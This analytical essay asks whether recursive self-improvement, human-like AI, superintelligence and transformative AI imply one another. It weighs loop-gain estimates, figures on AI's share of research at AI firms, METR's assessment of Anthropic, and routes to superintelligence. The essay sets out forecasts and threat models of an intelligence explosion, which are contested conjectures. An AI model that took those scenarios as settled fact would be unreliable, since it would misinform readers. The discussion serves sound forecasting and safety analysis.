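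The same essay separates the other properties. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a much more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use software tools. It would beat people at many tasks, including chess, which it could win by downloading a chess program. But it could not acquire a skill from experience until its makers retrained it. Such a system would have something close to a human range of abilities without learning as people do. They expect AI to change the economy long before it is fully human-like, because it is superhuman in some ways and worse than a toddler in others. They also think we might have "AGI while being far from recursive self-improvement, or vice versa". Research on AI has its own bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas.

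In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025) objects that the term "AGI" suggests a single thing that will arrive as a single event, and that general intelligence is a single quantity. He writes that people are free to believe all this but should argue for each part separately. He also shows that an economic definition is unstable, using the example of AGI as a system that can do 90% of economically important tasks. Machines long ago took over skilled work such as copying manuscripts and typesetting, and people moved on to other jobs. Read literally, the definition therefore implies that humanity has already reached AGI several times.

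Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also want to drop AGI as a milestone, but they keep superintelligence. In place of AGI they would track three abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. They prefer specific abilities because AI doesn't gain them in a predictable order. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter r in "strawberry", and AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. An AI that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not it can drive a car. They keep superintelligence because they think being vastly better than humans at virtually all tasks is a much clearer target. Although they separate the milestones, they still link self-improvement to superintelligence, which they think "would likely emerge through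 an intelligence recursion", their name for a closed loop run by a large population of AIs doing AI research.

### Twelve implications and their counterexamples

Each of the twelve possible implications has at least one counterexample.

| Claimed implication | Counterexample | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RSI → human-like AI | Programs found better neural network designs in 2017 and could do little else | Actual, but RSI only of the weakest degree |
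| RSI → superintelligence | AI improves itself until further gains become too hard, and levels off below the best humans in many fields | Hypothetical |
| RSI → transformative AI | Anthropic's models help to build their successors, and society has not changed as it did in the Industrial Revolution | Actual so far, for partial RSI |
| Human-like AI → RSI | An AI matches the median adult at everything, and the median adult cannot do AI research | Hypothetical |
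| Human-like AI → superintelligence | An AI learns and reasons as people do but never gets beyond the level of a competent professional | Hypothetical |
| Human-like AI → transformative AI | A human-level AI costs more to run than the workers it would replace | Hypothetical |
| Superintelligence → RSI | The owners use it for medicine and forbid it to do AI research | Hypothetical |
| Superintelligence → human-like AI | A collection of services outdoes people at nearly everything but learns and works in ways unlike any human mind | Hypothetical |
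| Superintelligence → transformative AI | The developers never deploy it | Hypothetical |
| Transformative AI → RSI | People build every new model unaided, and firms gradually reorganise around the results | Hypothetical |
| Transformative AI → human-like AI | Thousands of specialised systems run factories, laboratories and transport, and none can do another's job | Hypothetical |
| Transformative AI → superintelligence | AI is no better than an average office worker but costs a hundredth as much | Hypothetical |

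Only two of the twelve counterexamples are actual cases, and sceptics could reject both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that more AI participation in research does not by itself show a sustained loop of self-improvement. Anyone who reserves "RSI" for such a loop will regard all twelve as hypothetical. Hypothetical cases are still enough to show that none of the four logically implies another.

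Some rows also depend on the definition. Togelius tries to make the economic definition of AGI as defensible as possible, and his version requires the system to be fast and cheap enough to compete with an average professional. An AI that costs more than the workers it would replace doesn't meet that definition, so it is an example of human-like AI that isn't economically transformative only if human-likeness depends on ability alone.

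### Where the definitions force a link

The claim that none of the four implies another fails in one important case. The first steps of Good's argument imply that a superintelligence must be better than people at AI research, unless AI research is one of the few exceptions that Bostrom's "virtually all" allows. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that Bostrom's definition covers scientific creativity.

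AI research consists of mathematics, programming, designing experiments and judging which ideas are promising, and other sciences need the same skills. It is hard to imagine a machine that far surpasses people at all of these, and at physics and chemistry, but cannot combine them to improve an AI system. In practice, then, superintelligence entails the *capacity* for RSI.

Superintelligence does not entail that anyone uses its capacity to build a successor, as the seventh row of the table illustrates. Nor does it entail a loop gain of 1 or more. Even if a system were better than every human researcher, few improvements might remain, or each might require more resources than the last. Drexler's distinction between learning and competence also applies. A superintelligence would not have to learn or modify itself to build a successor, so even a fixed version would have the capacity.

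Other definitions make further concepts imply one another. A superintelligence has nearly all human abilities, so it can be unlike people only in how it learns and how it works internally. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* defines AGI as AI able to do any cognitive task that a human can. Some humans do AI research, so such AGI is also capable of RSI. AGI that meets only the median-human standard of Genewein and colleagues need not be. Similarly, Karnofsky's job-market description of transformative AI requires the ability to do most jobs, and therefore a wide range of human abilities, but a definition based on effects does not require that range.

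Most of these exceptions concern what a system *could* do. The claim that the four are separable is stronger when it concerns what actually happens: whether the research takes place, whether the gains continue and whether the economy changes.

### A weak claim and a strong one

People who call the four properties separate may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is only that no property guarantees another, though one may make another very likely. The strong claim is that the paths to them are largely independent, so reaching one property is little evidence of when or whether the others will arrive.

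The two versions can lead to different forecasts. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 30% chance by 2050 and then learns that a superintelligence will exist in 2035. Their estimate should barely move under the strong version, perhaps to 35%, but it might rise to 90% under the weak version, which rules out only a rise to 100%.

Drexler holds the weak version. He thinks the mechanisms behind a possible intelligence explosion are already at work, and that automated research could take AI services to a superintelligent level without a self-transforming agent, at a pace with no obvious limit.

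Hendrycks and colleagues take a similar view. They point out that even a tenfold speed-up from a closed loop would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They are more cautious about the effects of superintelligence. It might supply the plans for a missile defence system, but the time needed to build the system could still depend on a country's existing industry. Genewein and colleagues are cautious about an earlier step, writing that RSI "could potentially" produce an explosive transition, particularly if systems can improve themselves fully autonomously across a wide range of abilities.

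Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the strong version. They call the link between a system's properties and its impact "tenuous", and they expect innovation and adoption to proceed at human speed even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. But they concede that they could be wrong about RSI, that it might have some abrupt effects, and that the world needs early warning of it. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says he regards his framework as correct unless a discontinuity such as RSI occurs. He also calls AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so he disputes the speed and mechanism of the change more than its eventual size.

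This exception is important because the single-path view depends on RSI. Someone who expects a closed loop by 2030 can agree with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor write about AI without such a loop. Togelius does not quite hold the strong version either. He says the evidence for a single event and a single quantity is not particularly strong, which is a weaker claim than saying the properties are independent.

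The strong version also has to rule out links that run in unexpected directions. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a forum post, quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggesting one. If a human-level model could keep learning on the job, copies of it across the economy would learn every occupation and pool what they had learned. Patel thinks the resulting feedback loop "almost looks like a sort of intelligence explosion". If he is right, broad deployment and superintelligence are tightly linked, but deployment comes first and produces the jump in ability without any automated AI research. His suggestion is a conjecture, and it depends on continuous learning after release, which Narayanan and Kapoor described in 2025 as an open research problem.

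### Why counterexamples settle little

Supporters of a single trajectory can accept every row of the table and still argue that the links between the four are probable. People can imagine a counterexample to almost any claim about the future, so the probability of each link matters more than whether it always holds. Smoking, for example, does not entail lung cancer, and most smokers never get it, yet few links in medicine are better established.

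The rows differ greatly by that standard. A superintelligence that nobody ever deploys is conceivable, but its developers would have to spend a fortune on it and then forgo the income, and so would every rival that caught up. That is far-fetched unless they have some reason to hold back, such as a government ban or a system too dangerous to use. An AI that costs more than the workers it would replace is more plausible, but if running costs keep falling, its high cost may only delay economic transformation.

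The cases of transformation without superintelligence are much more plausible. Steam engines helped transform the economy without any intelligence, and cheap, merely competent AI might also help transform it. Supporters of a single path can concede this too, because their chain does not depend on the reverse links in the last three rows of the table.

Self-improvement that levels off is a more serious objection to it, but how serious depends on where the levelling off happens. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this mathematically. It places AGI at 0.50 and superintelligence at 0.80 on an illustrative scale of capability, and assumes that progress gets harder as the frontier advances. A "recursive reproduction number" serves as the loop gain.

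In one scenario the number stays below 1 throughout, but feedback still makes both AGI and superintelligence arrive earlier than they would without RSI. In a scenario with strong feedback, AGI arrives after 4.5 years and superintelligence after 4.95, less than six months later. The process eventually limits itself because rising difficulty pushes the number back below 1, but by then it has greatly shortened the transition.

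The thresholds and dates are invented for illustration, so the model is not evidence about which scenario is realistic. It does show that the objection "self-improvement will level off" is incomplete without reasons to think the levelling off will come before superintelligence.

The counterexamples are still useful, because if the links between the four are not true by definition, people who believe in them have to say how strong each one is and why. Anyone who claims that the four are independent in practice has to do the same, because a merely possible exception is no evidence of independence. Both sides then need evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research, whether there are other routes to superintelligence, how much the other three depend on human-likeness, and how quickly firms can put capable AI to use.

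Expert opinion offers only limited help, because the estimates are unstable and reflect the difficulty of the question more than the strength of the link between ability and economic change. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment. Taken at face value, the 69-year gap implies that researchers consider the link very loose. But a year earlier the medians were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years, and rewording a question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

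Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence or a transformative AI, so evidence on how either is linked to the other kinds of AI has to come from partial cases. These include AI assistance inside AI companies, narrow superhuman ability and the first firms to reorganise their work around AI. Such cases are weaker evidence than direct observation would be.

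## Whether AI doing AI research becomes self-sustaining

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so the debate is now about whether self-improvement can sustain itself. That depends on the loop gain, which is how much further improvement each improvement produces. Benchmarks don't measure it directly, so people infer it from things that are easier to observe, such as how much code AI writes or how fast scores rise. Much of the dispute is about whether those inferences are valid.

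### From delegated tasks to an explosion

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research its model Claude does, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Arvind Narayanan, who writes on Substack as aisnakeoil, replied that they were treating six different things as one. He did not define all six, but the differences between them suggest what evidence each would need.

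| Step | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Task delegation | Researchers hand tasks to AI, then check and repair the results | Records of who does what |
| Task automation | AI completes the tasks without help | Success rates on real research tasks when nobody intervenes |
| Process automation | AI also does the work between tasks, such as choosing what to try next | Whole projects that experts in the field accept |
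| Faster progress | Better models arrive sooner | Capability growth above the earlier trend |
| RSI | Each gain helps produce the next | The effect of a better model on the research behind its successor |
| Intelligence explosion | The gains sustain themselves and growth becomes very fast | Growth that keeps speeding up without extra staff or chips |

The table uses "RSI" in the broad sense, but what worries Narayanan most is "full RSI", a closed loop.

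Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is evidence about delegation and task automation. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Including tasks on which Claude collaborates raises the share above 90%, according to a guest post by the futurist Ramez Naam on the blog Noahpinion. The share done with full autonomy, level 5 on the index, was 0%. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for some caution.

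thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an extrapolation of the index by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will yield as quickly as the earlier ones did. The tasks that people still lead may well be the hardest to hand over.

OpenAI has published more direct evidence on task automation. It recorded how often its models completed real research tasks with and without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Naam reports that the models succeeded unaided on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes. July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of 2026.

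On METR's benchmark of mostly software tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the same 80% success rate on three-hour tasks. Naam estimates four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points on its capability index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. That is 16 times longer than the figure from OpenAI's own research. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a scoring rule, while a colleague's request often leaves out what everyone on the team already knows, so some gap was to be expected.

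The evidence on process automation is thinner. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show that agents may complete every technical step without producing research that experts would accept. Narayanan, whose group did this work, says the agents lack creativity and judgement, and he thinks AI might overcome these weaknesses in the near future.

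His doubts rest instead on his expectation that people will hand AI the work they understand well enough to specify and keep the "interstitial" work, which is hard to formalise but still essential. His precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected far more new software once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. The precedent shows that having AI write the code implies little by itself, though AI research might go differently because it is often easier to tell whether a model has improved than whether customers are better off.

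### Loop gain in numbers

Suppose a new training method improves a company's AI by 10%. The better AI speeds up research, which improves the AI by a further *g* × 10%, where *g* is the loop gain. Each later improvement is *g* times the one before. If *g* is 0.5, the improvements are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to 20%. In general, the total is 10% / (1 − *g*), as long as *g* is below 1.

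| Loop gain *g* | What a first gain of 10% grows to |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 100% |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If *g* is exactly 1, every round adds another 10%, and if it is higher, each round adds more than the last. The total is very sensitive to *g* just below 1. Raising *g* from 0.1 to 0.5 less than doubles the total, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by five.

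*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into links that companies could in principle measure. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. If a 1% rise in one quantity causes a 2% rise in a second, and a 1% rise in the second causes a 0.4% rise in a third, then the first affects the third with an elasticity of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it, and improvement sustains itself if that product exceeds 1.

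In the proposed loop, more capable AI makes research more productive. That research produces more efficient algorithms, which reach the same ability with less computing power, and these algorithms make AI more capable.

Historical data suggest that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency and research effort have each grown roughly threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 15% more research effort yields 15% more efficiency. For one ECI point to lead to another full point, it would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive. The group estimates from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point since the arrival of coding agents has raised productivity by about 9%. One point thus leads to about 0.6 of another, a loop gain of 0.6.

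Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the 9% has been rising. The result also depends heavily on *r*, the returns to research effort, which they set at 1. The estimates Chan and colleagues cite run from 1.2 to 1.9. With those values the same calculation gives a loop gain between 0.7 and 1.1, so whether the loop already sustains itself depends on this one uncertain input.

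Naam's estimate is much lower. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts the present loop gain between 0.1 and 0.2. On the scale used by Cunningham and colleagues, one ECI point would then make research only 1.5% to 3% more productive.

The two estimates differ by a factor of three to six, and existing data can't show which is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues consider the link from better AI to more productive research the hardest of the three to measure. They could estimate it from the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI, but they found no data on that share. They did find a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests the budget share may be changing fast.

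Cunningham and colleagues' figure also excludes financial loops, in which better AI brings a company more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. Their fuller model includes these loops, which add to the total and could help push it above 1. They left the loops out of the calculation partly because each cycle takes longer.

### How bottlenecks limit the speed-up

Loop gain can fall as AI improves, because parts of AI research that used to be minor start to limit overall progress.

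If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*). The tenfold limit is the case where nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous.

| Share of research time automated | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

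In the middle row, the first tenfold increase in AI speed makes research more than five times faster, but the next tenfold increase less than doubles research speed. A loop gain above 1 could therefore fall below 1 even if ideas did not become harder to find. To avoid this, AI would have to keep taking over the remaining tasks, which would move research down the table as well as across it.

The formula assumes that every project needs the same mixture of coding, thinking and experiments. Researchers can change the mixture, for instance by trying ten variations of an idea instead of working out in advance which is best. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his personal view, used a figure from Anthropic to test how freely they can do this. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers once spent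 half their time coding, and any additional code required a matching amount of other work, an eightfold increase would be impossible. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the amount of code, because researchers would spend all the time saved on the other work.

Kwa infers that coding can partly substitute for other research work, provided that people spend their time sensibly, which they may not. He gives examples from METR of code that colleagues would never have bothered to write by hand, including a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project, and suggests that people may be writing more code partly because it has become more fun.

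Computing power is harder to work around, since experiments run on chips and better researchers do not create more of them. Cunningham and colleagues list several more inputs that could run short, including data and people's sense of which ideas are promising. They also expect AI to be much better at improving some algorithms than others, which could produce "growth spurts". Suppose that two processes each account for half of a model's computation, and AI can only improve the first. Progress looks rapid until the first process needs almost no computation, and then it stops with the total merely halved. A company in the middle of such a spurt might measure a loop gain above 1 even if its progress is about to stop.

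### What AI assistance does for researchers

The estimate of 0.6 depends on how much more engineers and researchers achieve with AI, and most of the evidence comes from asking them. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. They recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, estimated 2 times for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of these gains.

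There is good reason to doubt researchers' impressions of how much AI speeds them up. An earlier METR experiment, which Kwa describes, randomly assigned the tasks on which experienced programmers could use AI. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. The tools were older and the programmers less used to them, so the result doesn't show that AI slows today's researchers, only that people can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. METR's (2026) review of an Anthropic risk report also criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed questions.

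Measuring code output avoids the problem of self-report, but Anthropic itself writes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa estimates the corresponding gain in research. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and nothing else got faster, a standard economic model gives an increase of √8, or about 2.8 times. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same function, as the earlier experiment loosely suggests, the figure is about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

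AI progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' labour, so making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds it up by less than 2.5 times. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. With the same chips, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. In April 2026 Anthropic said the effect of AI was well short of a doubling, and concentrated more in engineering than in research judgement. Kwa's estimate for the second quarter fits this, since researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

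### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of research at Anthropic, which is the most detailed outside evidence on whether progress has sped up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

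METR had unusual access to Anthropic. METR's own description, quoted by thezvi, lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount and training compute, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, although the companies it evaluates give it free use of their models.

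In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, but accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than METR would like.

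The main measurement that survived uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

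METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the index result. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Members of its team disagreed with one another. Infobae reports that the estimate could be too high because AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. The estimate could also turn out too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

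METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused "perhaps ≈80%" of it, in a passage that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion. If so, without AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of about 1.9 times.

That attribution is less certain than the acceleration itself. Ruling out training compute leaves other possible causes, and METR thinks some of them played a large part in late 2025. One candidate is the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well steady and accelerating curves predicted held-back data. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI traced to reasoning models. An invention like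 that can speed up progress without AI helping with the research.

A rough consistency check favours METR. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone requires researchers to be about 2.7 times as productive, close to Kwa's estimate from code. The two figures use different baseline periods, so the match may be partly luck.

Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates. In informal polls on the company's chat system, those using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not translate directly into a faster company. Even if the twelvefold gain were accurate, it would speed up progress only about fourfold by the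 same formula.

METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will matter more soon. In McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. If METR is right, progress became faster before AI automated the research process, so Narayanan's steps need not happen in the order he lists them. OpenAI's 15-minute figure would then be less reassuring than it looks. It is strong evidence that AI can't run a research programme alone, but a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time.

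### Why doubled speed does not show a loop gain of 1

METR's result doesn't show that self-improvement has taken off. Even if AI caused the whole 90% increase in speed, the increase could have come from a first gain of 90% with no feedback, a first gain of 45% with a loop gain of 0.5, or a first gain of 9% with a loop gain of 0.9. Comparing two periods can't distinguish these cases. In all three, Anthropic would settle at the new pace and stay there until something else changed.

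With a loop gain of 1 or more, progress would keep getting faster even if the company stopped adding staff, chips and money. Anthropic and its rivals have been adding all three, which makes it harder to tell whether the gain is that high. METR ruled out faster growth of *training* compute, but running large numbers of AI agents for research also takes computing power. OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that a surge in this spending could explain part of the acceleration. If it does, the pace may level off when the spending does.

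*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a mathematical model in which more staff and computing power make a company find improvements sooner but also use up the easy ones sooner. The two effects scale together, so progress speeds up while the loop gain stays the same. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop. To tell whether the loop is self-sustaining, one needs to estimate, over several generations of models, how much each improvement helps with the next and how much harder the next one is.

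A loop can also pass the threshold without anyone noticing. An improvement feeds back only once it is part of a working successor, so the length of a development cycle limits how fast gains compound. With a loop gain of 1.2 and a cycle of six months, an extra gain grows by at most 1.2 × 1.2, or 44%, in a year. On a chart of benchmark scores, that would be hard to distinguish from a good year of ordinary progress.

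A study of one company could also miss a loop that runs through several. Suppose that each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.6 units of further improvement at that company and, through published papers, departing employees or shared tools, 0.5 units at the other. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but the two together could, with a loop gain of 1.1. It is unknown how much leaks between AI companies in practice, and companies try to limit it with redactions like Anthropic's.

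### Whether ideas get harder faster than AI gets better

In Noahpinion, Smith, who is agnostic, reduces the dispute to whether ideas in AI research get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. He also summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who think ideas are probably getting harder to find. They accept that AI progress has accelerated but show that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement, and the results make them think an intelligence explosion is less likely than they did before.

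Rising costs do not settle whether AI research becomes self-sustaining. Most of the money in their data paid for chips and human researchers, but the question is what happens when AI does a growing share of the work at a falling price. Their evidence bears on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and much less on how quickly AI could offset that difficulty.

Naam makes a similar case from diminishing returns, and adds that progress would need exponentially more chips and money to keep accelerating. He also saw no sign yet that AI progress was speeding up. That claim, which he made in September, before METR's assessment, is the part of his case that has held up least well. His estimate of the loop could still be right, because a faster pace at one company is compatible with a loop gain of 0.2. But nearly all of the acceleration would then have to come from first gains, such as the arrival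 of good coding agents. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, and very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but he doubts there will be a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough.

thezvi regards METR's findings as confirmation of what the AI companies had been saying and is surprised mainly that others were surprised. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In thezvi's view, anyone who looked only at released models could still have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the trend was otherwise unchanged, and the unreleased models rule that out. By what he calls a naive extrapolation, full RSI may be less than a year away. He stresses that METR saw no clear bottlenecks in the way, and he suspects that the redacted evidence is stronger than what Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

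The point about unreleased models is good, since critics who rely on public scores are using old information. The point about bottlenecks is weaker. METR reported no evidence of a significant shortage of algorithms, computing power or data within the next 12 months, but it wrote that its view had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis. thezvi himself acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could still hit a bottleneck.

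The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, also quoted on Noahpinion, expects AI to improve at AI research as fast as it has at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI improves this fast wherever computers can check its answers and let it practise thousands of times, as they can in AI research. AI research also rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring areas, which current models have in abundance. Once AI matches the best researchers, he expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop.

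Parts of AI research do fit this description. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results take little computing power to check, as when AI makes an existing model run faster. Checking a new architecture takes much more, because someone has to train a model with it, perhaps a large one. A mathematical proof needs no comparable computing power. If every researcher did 50 times as much work with the same chips, Greenblatt's formula would give about nine times the pace of progress. That would still compress a decade of progress into little more than a year, but whether the acceleration would sustain itself depends, again, on how much harder the ideas become along the way.

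Companies could narrow the uncertainty considerably. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but this is expensive. A cheaper test would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

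Anthropic already has much of this information about itself. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that the company planned to publish an analysis of its speed of progress in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. Another estimate of the overall speed-up would add little to METR's. It would be more useful to publish how much each of the last few models raised the productivity of the research that produced the next one. Outsiders could use those figures to estimate the loop gain and see whether it is rising.

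## Whether superintelligence needs self-improvement, and whether self-improvement delivers it

Even with a loop gain well above 1, self-improvement might produce AI that is better at everything, as the single-path view predicts, or only at the tasks that AI companies know how to score. And if AI could become superintelligent without such a loop, evidence that self-improvement will stall would be less reassuring to people worried about superintelligence.

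### Four routes beyond the human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AGI to superintelligence. Companies could scale up current methods with more computing power. Researchers could discover a fundamentally different way of building AI. Many AI agents could form a collective that far outperforms any of its members. Or AI could improve itself recursively. These routes may run in parallel.

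Genewein and colleagues track scaling with *effective compute*, which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra chips. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of the same chips. Together, these factors multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade.

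These trends held over a decade in which people did nearly all AI research, so they do not depend on RSI. But they can't all continue for long. If spending grew 2.5-fold every year for ten years, it would reach nearly 10,000 times its starting level, more than the world could afford. Even if spending stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

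But making AI cheaper does not necessarily make it smarter. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute produces one step a year, and slower growth produces less. Companies could also run short of high-quality data, although models may be able to train on data they generate themselves.

A new paradigm might get round such limits, but nobody can predict when one will be found. Most of the past decade's gains in efficiency came from many small changes rather than breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence for why current methods might fall short. People can take in and pass on very little information at a time, which forces them to compress what they know into abstract ideas. A machine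 that can read several books in seconds may never need to do this, and so may not learn to. Models trained on human writing do pick up many human abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

Copies of an AI can pool what they learn in a way that human teams can't. If 1,000 copies each spent a month in a different occupation, their lessons could in principle be combined into one system with more than 80 years of varied experience. Genewein and colleagues think an AI that matched experts in a broad range of fields, without surpassing them in any, would arguably already be a weak form of superintelligence. However, large groups are hard to coordinate, and copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so they may all miss an idea that a problem requires.

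RSI could speed up the other three routes. AIs doing research could make algorithms more efficient, try out many more candidate paradigms and find better ways for agents to divide their work. But RSI is limited by the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that only part of each potential gain survives the research pipeline. If a company can test only ten ideas a week, increasing AI's output from a hundred promising ideas a week to a thousand will not help much.

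In practice, the developers of any superintelligence will have had some help from AI. But the single-path view depends on their needing a self-sustaining loop, and there is no good reason to think they would. In the model from *Recursive Criticality*, the threshold for such a loop depends on how the research system works, not on how intelligent its AI is. A loop could become self-sustaining well before AI reaches the human level, or AI could go far beyond that level while the loop gain stays below 1.

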